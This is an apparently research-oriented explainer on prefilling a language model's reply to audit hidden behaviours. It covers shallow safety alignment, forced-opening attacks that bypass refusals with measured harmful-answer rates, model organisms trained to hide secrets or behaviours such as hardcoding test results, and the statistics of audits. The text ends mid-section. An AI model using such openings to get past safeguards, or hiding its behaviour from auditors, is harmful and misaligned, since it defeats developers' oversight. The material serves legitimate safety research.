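# Forcing the first tokens of a language model's response to probe its hidden dispositions

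## What does it mean to force the first tokens of a response?

In prefilling, a person writes the first words of a language model's reply, called the prefill or forced opening, and the model writes the rest. Software developers adopted it to control the format of answers. Researchers in AI safety now use it to look for hidden dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to say or do something under given conditions, whether or not they show in ordinary use.

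A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. It gives "Paris" nearly all of the probability after "The capital of France is", but spreads the probability over dozens of names after "My favorite city is". In a step called sampling, a program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Because the picks are random, the same question can bring different replies. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. In the programming interface of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, temperature runs from 0 to 2, and higher values make the output more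 random, according to the interface's manual, *Chat Completions API*.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce four more, as if the text came from an exam paper. Post-training then gives the model its assistant character. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for Tulu-3, an open model whose developers published the training data. Tulu-3 learns first from example conversations, then from comparisons between better and worse replies, and finally from a reward for correct answers in subjects like mathematics and code, where a program can check them. Its safety data teach it to refuse requests on 36 topics in ten categories, from harmful requests to questions that treat the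 assistant as a person with its own tastes. Most developers don't publish such data, so outsiders have to use a model's responses to work out what it has learned to avoid.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common view that a base model can already simulate many of the speakers in its training text, and that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of them. On this view, the assistant is one of the personas, or characters, the model can speak as.

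Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens after post-training. The software uses a format called a chat template to turn the list of messages into one long sequence, with special tokens that show where each turn starts and whose it is. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The sequence usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it. The assistant's response is whatever tokens follow that marker, and anyone who controls the sequence can put words there.

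### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude, the model made by the company Anthropic, for its favorite color. Write x for everything in the sequence at that moment: the question, any instructions from the developer, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Left alone, the model samples a reply y one token at a time, and the probability of any particular reply is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

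A developer can instead start the reply. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of advice for developers, the supplied opening concedes that an AI assistant has no favorite color and adds that, if it had to pick, "it would be green because". Claude takes over after "because" and supplies a reason. Call the opening s. The model now draws its continuation from a different distribution:

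p(y | x, s) = p(y₁ | x, s) · p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, s, y₁, y₂) · …

This product does not include p(s | x), the probability that Claude would have written s by itself. The procedure therefore gives a continuation whether Claude would write s in every reply or in one in a million.

Prefilling a response requires only a tiny change in software. A template normally ends a finished message with a marker that closes the turn. For a prefill, the program omits that marker, so the sequence stops in the middle of the assistant's message and the most likely next token continues the sentence.

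Prefilling changes only the model's input. The weights, which are the numbers that training sets, stay the same, so in a new conversation without the forced opening the model behaves as it always did. Prefilling therefore differs from further training, which changes the weights, and from steering, in which a researcher alters the model's internal activations while it runs.

The model also keeps no separate record of which tokens it wrote, and the sequence doesn't label them by author. In an ordinary reply, each token the model produces is fed back as input for the next step, in the same form as the developer's tokens here. The model therefore reads s as the beginning of its own answer. Style or content may still reveal the insertion, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models can detect it.

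In the color example, the developer supplied the word "green", so the reply shows what reasons Claude gives for liking green but not whether Claude would have picked it. If the developer had stopped two words earlier, after "would be", Claude would have chosen the color, though the developer would still have decided that it should pick one. When the method is used as a measurement, where the opening ends is therefore part of the experiment's design. That point is also easy to lose track of afterwards. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a test bed of models with planted behaviors, the prefilling tool returns the opening and the continuation as one text, so whoever reads the result has to remember where the opening ends.

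### Where the text can go

The simplest variant is to force the opening of the visible answer. The forced text can be a single character or a couple of sentences. Wang and colleagues use roughly the first 25 words of a reply and stop mid-sentence.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a separate section between two markers, and a researcher can prefill that section instead of the answer. Rager and colleagues, who call this thought token forcing, insert a short phrase right after the opening marker and let the model continue from there. Hugging Face warns that in the Transformers library, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning section before the model has written anything in it, so the model answers without reasoning there. To influence the reasoning, the researcher has to put the prefilled text inside the reasoning section and leave the section open.

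In user-turn sampling, the researcher ends the sequence with the marker for the user's turn, and the model writes what the user would say next. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* because training a model to keep a secret may mainly affect what it says as the assistant, and might not apply when it speaks as somebody else. They also combine this method with forced first tokens by writing the first words of the user's turn themselves.

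In raw completion, the model gets plain text without the chat template or its roles and continues it, much as a base model would. In one of their tests, Sheshadri and colleagues supply only the word "Dear" and let the model continue the letter.

A researcher can also invent a whole earlier assistant turn. Wang and colleagues ask a model whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, insert a complete answer in favor of the side it does not usually take, and then have the user ask for one final answer. Because the inserted text is in an earlier turn, the model writes the final answer from the start and can contradict the inserted one without breaking off mid-sentence.

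Anyone who can download a model's weights can use all five variants, because they can build any sequence of tokens. With a closed model, researchers can use only the variants that the company's API allows.

| Variant | What the interface has to allow |
|---|---|
| Opening in the visible answer | An unfinished assistant message at the end of the conversation |
| Opening in the reasoning | Text inside a reasoning section that stays open |
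| User-turn sampling | Sampling after the marker for the user's turn |
| Raw completion | Input without the chat template |
| Invented earlier turn | A conversation history that the caller writes |

Forcing the first tokens doesn't require access to the model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds in tokens and samples tokens, even if it needs an unusual form of access such as sampling from a half-finished user turn. Methods that read or alter activations are white-box. The distinction matters in practice because, as they note, outside auditors who examine a model before its release generally get only black-box access.

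Companies differ in whether they let callers force the start of a response. DeepSeek allows it for both the answer and the reasoning, as a beta feature. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, every model from Claude 4.6 on returns an error if the caller writes the start of the last assistant message, but earlier models still accept this, and callers can still invent turns elsewhere in the conversation. Claude's reasoning is harder to access because the API returns it in encrypted form. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for its newest models also returns an error if a caller edits the messages before a piece of reasoning, unless the caller agrees to drop that reasoning. Anthropic says this rule is meant to stop rivals from copying its models by training on their reasoning, but it also restricts researchers who want to change the earlier messages and see how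 the model's reasoning continues.

Some closed models accept a prefill only in the answer, not in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues partly worked around this by opening an imitation reasoning section inside the visible reply. Rager and colleagues did much the same with Claude Haiku 3.5, which they first instructed to reason between tags. The model then writes text that looks like reasoning, in a place where its training may not have put any. How closely this text corresponds to the model's actual reasoning is an open question.

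### A fact, a behavior or a value

Researchers force openings in the hope of learning quite different things about a model, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

A fact is information that the model has and can use. For example, Cywiński and colleagues trained one model to give advice suited to a user of a particular gender but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. A model trained on purpose to hide something its makers know is called a model organism, and the person or program that tries to find out what it hides is called the auditor. Here the auditor's task has a right answer, so if the continuation of a forced opening contains that answer, and would not contain it by luck, it matters little how unnatural the opening was.

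A behavior is something the model tends to do. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, including giving way to users who are wrong and writing code that contains the expected test results instead of a real solution. The natural measure of a behavior is its propensity, the probability that the model shows it on a given prompt when nothing is forced. A forced opening can bring out either an instance of the behavior or a description of it. Sheshadri and colleagues score the two separately, and count a response as a confession only if the model states its hidden behavior. A model could describe a behavior it doesn't have, or never mention one it does. A rate measured after a forced opening is a rate under p(y | x, s), so it doesn't estimate the propensity unless something else establishes how the two are related.

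A value is harder to identify. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona by its consistent values and allows its behavior to vary, as when the same person writes formally at work and casually to friends. Predicting what the speaker does therefore requires knowing both the persona and the situation. On this view, a single continuation, forced or free, cannot establish a value, because a value shows in the pattern across situations. Wang and colleagues take a modest step toward testing for such a pattern with questions about games and similar matters. They ask each question in seven rewordings and keep it only if the model gives the same answer to all of them. This establishes a stable preference between two options, which is much less than establishing a value like honesty. Even a stable behavior doesn't show which value, if any, produced it. One of the planted behaviors in *AuditBench*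 is to withhold information from users who might harm animals, and a model could do that out of something like concern for animals or from a narrow habit picked up from its training examples.

The researcher writes part of the answer, which complicates all of these inferences. Rager and colleagues caution that a prefill can introduce the evaluator's biases into the reply, so they test what it produces. They use forced openings to make a model list topics it will not discuss, then have it write six requests about each topic. They give the model these requests without the forced opening and record the topic as refused only if it refuses at least half of them. Ordinary sampling can thus test a hypothesis about behavior that came from a prefill, but there is no equally simple check for a value.

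### From formatting aid to audit

Developers used the technique for routine purposes. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, the user asks for a product description as structured data, and the reply is made to start with a single curly bracket. The model then gives the product's name, size and price without a preamble. The sample code calls Claude 2.1, a model from late 2023. Anthropic's later guidance lists other uses, such as resuming an interrupted reply, reminding the model of earlier context in a long conversation, or getting past a needless refusal. Anthropic explains there that it ended support for the technique because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most of these uses unnecessary. Similarly, researchers studying reasoning found that starting the reply with "Let's think step by step" led models to write out intermediate steps.

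Safety researchers became interested in prefills because of their effect on refusals. Wang and colleagues trace this research to Vega and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that starting a model's response with compliant words could make it answer requests it was trained to refuse. Others took this weakness as a sign of shallow alignment, in which post-training changes a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. Some tried to fix the weakness. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues proposed a special token that a model can use to discard an unsafe beginning and start again.

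In 2025, researchers began using the same property in alignment audits, which investigate whether a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, asked teams to find it, and introduced user-turn sampling for this purpose. That same year, Rager and colleagues used prefills to probe for refused topics, and Cywiński and colleagues used them to probe for secret facts. *AuditBench* followed in 2026 with 56 models to audit. It gives an AI investigator several tools, including prefilling and white-box methods that read the model's activations.

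## Why do the opening words decide so much of what follows?

Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that forced openings affect refusals. This is the best-studied case of first words deciding what follows, and the reasons for it matter for understanding what a forced opening measures. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT with their base models and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Both models are long out of date, but later research still starts from these results.

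### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues sent the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much such phrases mattered, the researchers made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with them. Without a forced opening, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 14.4% with the opening "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

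Nobody had trained these base models to refuse, but their training text contained many refusals, and someone who has just apologized and said "I cannot" rarely goes on to do what was asked. A developer could therefore get most of the measured safety by making a few opening phrases more probable, without changing the rest of the model.

To check whether Meta's and Google's training had worked this way, Qi and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

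D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If one model gives them 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.8 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 75% and 25% instead, again reversed between the models, it is about 0.55.

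The researchers needed the same text for both models, so they had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. At every position k they gave the chat model and the base model the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and compared their predictions for the next token:

D( p_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. At the start of the reply, the chat model strongly favors a refusal and the base model does not. Further into a harmful answer, the two make similar predictions about how it continues. Qi and colleagues cite this pattern as evidence for shallow alignment.

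Their extreme example shows why ordinary sampling would miss it. Split a harmful answer h into its first token h₁ and the rest. The probability of the whole answer is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest | x, h₁)

Training could reduce the probability of an answer's opening to 0 but leave the probability of the rest, given that opening, at 1. The model would then never give the answer, however many replies a researcher sampled. Forcing the opening leaves only the second probability, which training did not change. Llama-2 and Gemma behaved roughly like this. As Qi and colleagues forced more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which the chat models completed it rose from near zero to over 50%.

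Another experiment tests the same claim. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated this with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak penalty on the rest, the rate rose to only 4.6%. Constraining those five positions preserved nearly all of the safety behavior. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curve, because two models can differ in many ways that don't affect safety.

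### Why training changes so little after the start

Part of the explanation is that training gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad start. People who write example replies for it to imitate don't begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening to recover from.

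Refusals in the training data also mostly affect how the model predicts their first words. Training adjusts the weights along a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would make the example reply more probable. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes little to this gradient. The experiment with forced apologies showed that the base model can already predict much of a refusal once it has begun, so those later tokens change the weights little.

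Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this idea into a theorem. They say that a base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of replies if, for every reply y and every margin ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

The argument's main assumption is that, in both the refusals and the harmful answers used in safety training, the model is nearly certain of each next token after some position t_c. Any finite reply literally meets this condition, because t_c can be its last position. The assumption supports the argument only if t_c is small, so that the model becomes nearly certain after a few tokens.

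The first step of the proof concerns the last stage of the model's computation. The model produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let p be the vector of probabilities at a late position and A the matrix that gives the effect of each score on each probability. For softmax, A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. The sum of its squared entries is therefore no larger than its trace:

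‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σ p(v)² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

When one token has nearly all the probability, changing the scores hardly changes the probabilities. The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores, so if their effect on the scores is at most a constant C, their effect on the late probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε).

That bound doesn't depend on the training method. Lyu and colleagues apply it to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example refusals, and to direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. Both methods use the logarithm of each token's probability, and the gradient of that logarithm is the probability's gradient divided by the probability. So at the start of training, a late token's contribution to the gradient is at most about C√(2ε)/(1 − ε), a limit that goes to zero with ε and doesn't apply to early tokens.

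The last step is to show that this remains true as training goes on, because each update could make the late tokens less certain. Let η be the size of a step, ∇L the gradient of the training loss, and B a bound on the second derivative of the late probabilities. The margin then grows according to

εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + C√(2εₖ) · η‖∇L‖ + (B/2) · η²‖∇L‖²

Suppose also that ‖∇L‖ never exceeds G, and let α be the larger of C/√2 and √(B/2). Then √ε grows by at most αηG per step. If training runs for K steps with

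η ≤ ( √(ε₀ + δ) − √ε₀ ) / (αKG)

the predictions at late positions end within δ of the base model's. Since the assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals, the conclusion applies after a forced opening too: once the opening is longer than t_c, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

The theorem assumes that training gets the first few tokens right, and proves only that it leaves later positions almost unchanged. The condition on η also limits the total amount of training, because taking more steps requires making each one smaller. The result therefore doesn't cover long training runs.

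The bigger problem is that the measurements fall well short of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and computed the probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token. It rose sharply after the first positions but leveled off at around 0.5, far from the near-certainty in the definition. At that level, ε is 0.5 and the bound on ‖A‖² is 1, which every distribution satisfies, so the theorem in its strict form doesn't constrain these models. Lyu and colleagues present the measurements only as a softer version of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well.

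A weaker version of the conclusion is still plausible. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the base model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. For a later word at 50%, it is 0.5, which is still substantial, especially since a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens. But much of the push on later words may favor one phrasing of the refusal over another and have little effect on whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues also measured gradients while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, and found them much larger at the first few positions. This training moved the model away from refusals, but the same logic applies, because the chat model gave the first words of a harmful answer the lowest probability.

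### A rival explanation

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, agree that the training signal concentrates on early tokens but give a different reason. Lyu and colleagues argue that the model has little left to learn at later tokens, whereas Bach and colleagues argue that it has plenty left to learn there but the signal is too weak. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them get gradient from many terms of the loss. They also argue that late tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which dilute the signal.

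The second argument is doubtful. During training, a transformer processes all positions of a reply in parallel, and the loss at a late token passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at an early one. Long backward chains were a problem for older recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time.

To locate the unfinished learning, Bach and colleagues count base-favored tokens, their term for vocabulary entries that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. These numbers fit the theory poorly, because if base-favored tokens mark incomplete learning, there should be more of them late in the reply, not fewer. Most are also punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison pairs the base model of Llama 3.1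 with the chat model of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

Their intervention is more informative. While the chat model generated text, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more, in proportion to the difference. Among replies that began with four forced tokens of a harmful answer, this cut the harmful share from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on general benchmarks moved by less than two points. The method can only amplify differences that already exist between the two models, so the chat model's predictions after a bad opening must still have leaned toward refusal, though too weakly to show in ordinary sampling. This counts against the strictest reading of shallow alignment, under which the two models' predictions would match by then. The test is mild, though, because the amplification began at the fifth token, where the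 models still differ considerably.

Their divergence curve for Llama 3.1 8B has the same shape as the older ones, falling from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. On the two-token scale above, 0.5 is close to the divergence produced by a reversal from 75–25 to 25–75. So even in a model with shallow alignment, the later predictions resemble the base model's without matching them. Experiments don't clearly favor either account, and the choice between them matters less to an auditor than this shared finding.

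### How deep do refusals go in newer models?

If shallow alignment comes partly from missing data, developers can supply the data. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which a reply switches abruptly from a harmful answer to a refusal. The refusal came at the very start half of the time, and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens otherwise. They mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other behavior. The resulting text is barely coherent, so neither human writers nor the model would produce it unprompted.

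On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the training cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% after five forced tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after forty. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, as it should if the training reached deeper into the response. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how far such protection extends. They forced openings of between 25 and a few thousand tokens and looked for a refusal in the next 50. With 25 forced tokens, refusal rates that had been close to 100% fell below 10%, even for gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training still refused in 47% to 61% of cases after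 500 tokens, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never did. Recovery training therefore still works after long forced openings, but less well as they get longer. The researchers detected refusals by keywords, which missed cases where a model switched to harmless text without a stock refusal phrase, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

These models are more than a year old. Some APIs reject forced openings, as the one for recent Claude models does, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the newest models recover better.

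Zhang and colleagues also found that they could restore refusals by interrupting a harmful answer with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, as if a new reply were starting. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 forced tokens. This closely fits shallow alignment, because the marker returns the model to the one position where training has made refusals likely, now with the harmful text in its context. The result also shows that a model can continue a harmful answer while still being disposed to refuse it if given a fresh start.

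Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations at the inserted marker distinguish harmful from harmless conversations. A simple linear classifier trained on these activations was over 99.5% accurate in every model family they tried. Classifiers that used the activations at the last ordinary token were consistently less accurate. But a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the refusals after the marker are better evidence about behavior than the classifier's accuracy.

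Developers have also begun to apply safety training to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with separate rewards for assessing the risk of a request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and giving useful advice. They then measured how far the trained models diverged from the original at each token position, averaging over all replies long enough to reach that position. The divergence stayed high throughout on safety data and low on general data. But they don't specify whether the safety replies were harmful answers, as in Qi and colleagues' test, or safe ones. This matters because a model can diverge from the original throughout a long refusal and still comply after a harmful opening.

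Training a model to reason about safety does not guarantee depth either. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports low or steadily falling divergence for STAR-1 and SafeChain, two earlier methods that train models on examples of safe reasoning, and high, sustained divergence only for its own method. The paper shares several authors with *SAVeR²*, so the two favorable curves are not independent. *EOPSA* (2026), a third paper with overlapping authors, gives reason for caution in reading all such curves. Of the tokens on which a model in training differed most from its teacher, only 29.0% belonged to classes that matter for safety, though these made up 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest was largely style. High divergence late in a reply may therefore reflect learned changes in phrasing.

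Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, take the opposite approach and use the concentration. They had versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply, and they used reinforcement learning to reward the right decision. They then compared each trained model with the same model given the instructions but not the training. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment would be, peaked near where the decision would be, and then faded. They measured it on plain replies from the original chat model, which contain no assessment or decision, so the peak corresponds to the decision only in its distance from the start of the reply.

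Ma and colleagues' forced openings are more direct evidence. On 104 held-out harmful conversations, they wrote the assessment and the decision themselves and let the model write only the reply. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained models replied safely every time, much as base Llama-2 had after an apology. When they forced a decision to comply, the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, but the trained ones remained much safer. One version of the trained Llama was about as safe as when it made the decision itself. The training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decisions, despite the fading divergence. They also tried forcing a refusal followed by some tokens of a harmful reply. The trained Llama became less safe only gradually as the forced text got longer, but the trained Qwen3 was barely more resistant than the untrained version once the text was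 long enough.

### Reading the continuation

Where alignment is shallow, a forced opening s has a fairly definite meaning:

p_aligned(y | x, s) ≈ p_base(y | x, s)

An auditor who forces the opening sees something close to what the base model would write after the same question and opening. This helps show what a model knows, because a trained denial can disappear while the information stays in the weights. It is much weaker evidence of a disposition. Base Llama-2-7B answered two thirds of harmful requests when left alone, but an auditor who saw only its replies after "I apologize, but I cannot" would have concluded that it was safe. A forced admission could mislead in the same way, since admissions also have a usual way of continuing. When the base model is public, the auditor can check for this by giving it the same question and opening. If it continues in the same way, the continuation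 is not evidence of anything post-training added.

Almost all of these measurements concern refusals of harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning suggests that other trained behavior will be shallow to the extent that its opening makes the rest predictable, as the opening of a stock denial does. A habit of inserting a particular flaw into code probably isn't shallow, because the first line of a program doesn't determine where the flaw goes, and the model would still have a lot to learn from the later tokens during training.

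When alignment is deep, positive results are rarer and negative ones are harder to interpret. A model that breaks off after the forced opening and refuses may have no disposition to continue, or it may have one that training suppresses well. Llama-2 with recovery training is an example of suppression. It hardly ever completed a harmful answer after a forced opening, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it produce such answers, so the ability had survived. Training a model not to confess after a forced opening creates the same ambiguity for hidden behaviors.

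An auditor therefore needs to estimate how deep the training goes before interpreting a refusal, and can't assume that the depth is the same across models. Ma and colleagues used the same method on Llama and Qwen3 and got lasting protection in one and very little in the other. One way to estimate the depth is to vary the length of the forced opening on requests where the model's unforced behavior is already known. If refusals on those requests disappear after five tokens, a refusal that persists after forty on the question of interest is worth investigating. If they persist at every length, a refusal on that question may only reflect the same training.

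## What does a forced opening measure that repeated sampling does not?

Repeated sampling and forced openings measure different quantities when an auditor tests whether a model shows some behavior B on a prompt x. In repeated sampling, the auditor lets the model answer many times and counts how often B appears. With a forced opening, the auditor makes the response begin with s and looks at what follows.

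Choose a number of tokens k, and sort all possible replies by their first k tokens, counting the marker that ends a reply as a token. Each reply then belongs to exactly one opening, so the probabilities add up:

P(B | x) = Σₛ P(B and s | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(B | x, s)

The left side is the propensity, and repeated sampling estimates it directly. A prefill estimates P(B | x, s), the chance that a reply to x beginning with s shows B, for one chosen s and leaves out the weight P(s | x). Suppose a model opens with s once in 1,000 replies and then shows B 90% of the time. An auditor who forces s will see B in about 90% of continuations, but this opening adds only 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 to the propensity. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call P(B | x, s) the prefix value function in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

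If the interface reports token probabilities, the auditor can compute the missing weight by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in s. Since every term in the sum is positive, this gives a lower bound:

P(B | x) ≥ P(s | x) · P(B | x, s)

The bound is nearly useless for long openings. If an opening has 30 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 50%, the whole opening has a probability of about one in a billion. The model may still often begin with a paraphrase of that opening, because each paraphrase adds its own term to the sum. A tiny P(s | x) therefore shows that this exact wording is rare, as almost any wording would be, but not whether the behavior is rare.

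### How much a positive result should change an auditor's mind

Even without the weight, a result after a forced opening can be evidence about a model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trait T. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the model shows B:

P(T | B) / P(not T | B) = P(T) / P(not T) × P(B | x, s, T) / P(B | x, s, not T)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the opening produces B in models with the trait and in models without it. Take a leading opening that practically states the behavior, and a neutral one that only starts the subject:

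| Opening | B in models with the trait | B in models without it | Belief after seeing B | Belief after not seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |

The leading opening produces the behavior in nearly twice as many of the models that have the trait as the neutral opening does. But when the behavior appears, the leading opening raises the odds that the model has the trait by a factor of only 1.5, because most models without the trait would show the behavior too. The neutral opening raises those odds by a factor of 25. When the behavior doesn't appear, the leading opening is more informative, since a model with the trait would rarely fail to show it. In this example, a leading opening is better for ruling a trait out than for establishing it, provided that nobody has trained the model to break off after forced openings.

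Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same argument about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure gives 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures give only 2.92 bits. If both rates are 90%, no number of failures gives any evidence. Kaur concludes that an attack's success rate, which testers usually report, is the wrong measure of its value. The same applies to the share of forced openings that "worked".

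Auditors often don't know how often models without the trait show B. They can measure this rate on control models or estimate it roughly from the base model. Drawing more continuations is a poor substitute. If nine of ten continuations from the leading opening show B, the figures in the table would raise the auditor's belief that the model has the trait to about 52%, assuming that every model without the trait shows B exactly 60% of the time. If some of them show it 90% of the time, a thousand continuations couldn't distinguish them from models with the trait. Testing more control models or using different openings would help more.

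### Sampling until it happens

Repeated sampling needs no opening and no control models, but it can take a lot of replies. If a behavior has propensity p, the chance of missing it in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, you need about 300 replies if its propensity is 1%, and about 3,300 for the 0.0009 route above. If n replies contain no cases, the propensity could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Measuring a propensity p takes far more replies than seeing one case, because the relative error is about 1/√(np). An estimate good to within 10% needs around 100 cases, or 100/p replies, which is about 111,000 for a propensity of 0.0009.

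Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much testing only one reply per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around refusals. For each request, they took one greedy reply, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1. They counted the requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

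| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many of these requests, then, an auditor would have found the behavior without forcing the opening. The right-hand column probably overstates how many, because a language model judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The judge's error rate on replies from Phi-4 and Olmo was probably well below that, since their figures are lower, but with this many samples its mistakes can be as common as the behavior.

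Raising the temperature makes rare replies more common. At temperature τ, the program replaces each token's probability p(v) with one proportional to p(v) raised to the power 1/τ. If a token has a probability of 1% at τ = 1 and its only alternative has 99%, its probability rises to about 9% at τ = 2. This can be enough to produce a reply without the opening that the model almost always uses. But the change applies to every token in the reply. If each step had a 1% chance of producing a token that ruins the text, that chance also rises to about 9%, and a reply of 100 tokens would almost never avoid such a token. A forced opening changes only the start, and the model can write the rest at its usual temperature.

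Like a prefill, high-temperature sampling gives a rate that isn't the model's propensity in ordinary use. Sampling at temperature 1 measures what users would see only if the product runs at the same temperature with the same instructions.

### Putting the weight back

Importance sampling is a standard way to make rare cases common without losing track of how rare they are. A researcher samples replies from a second distribution q, under which B is frequent, and weights each reply by how much more or less probable it is under the real model p:

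P(B | x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [ p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x) ] · 1[yᵢ shows B]

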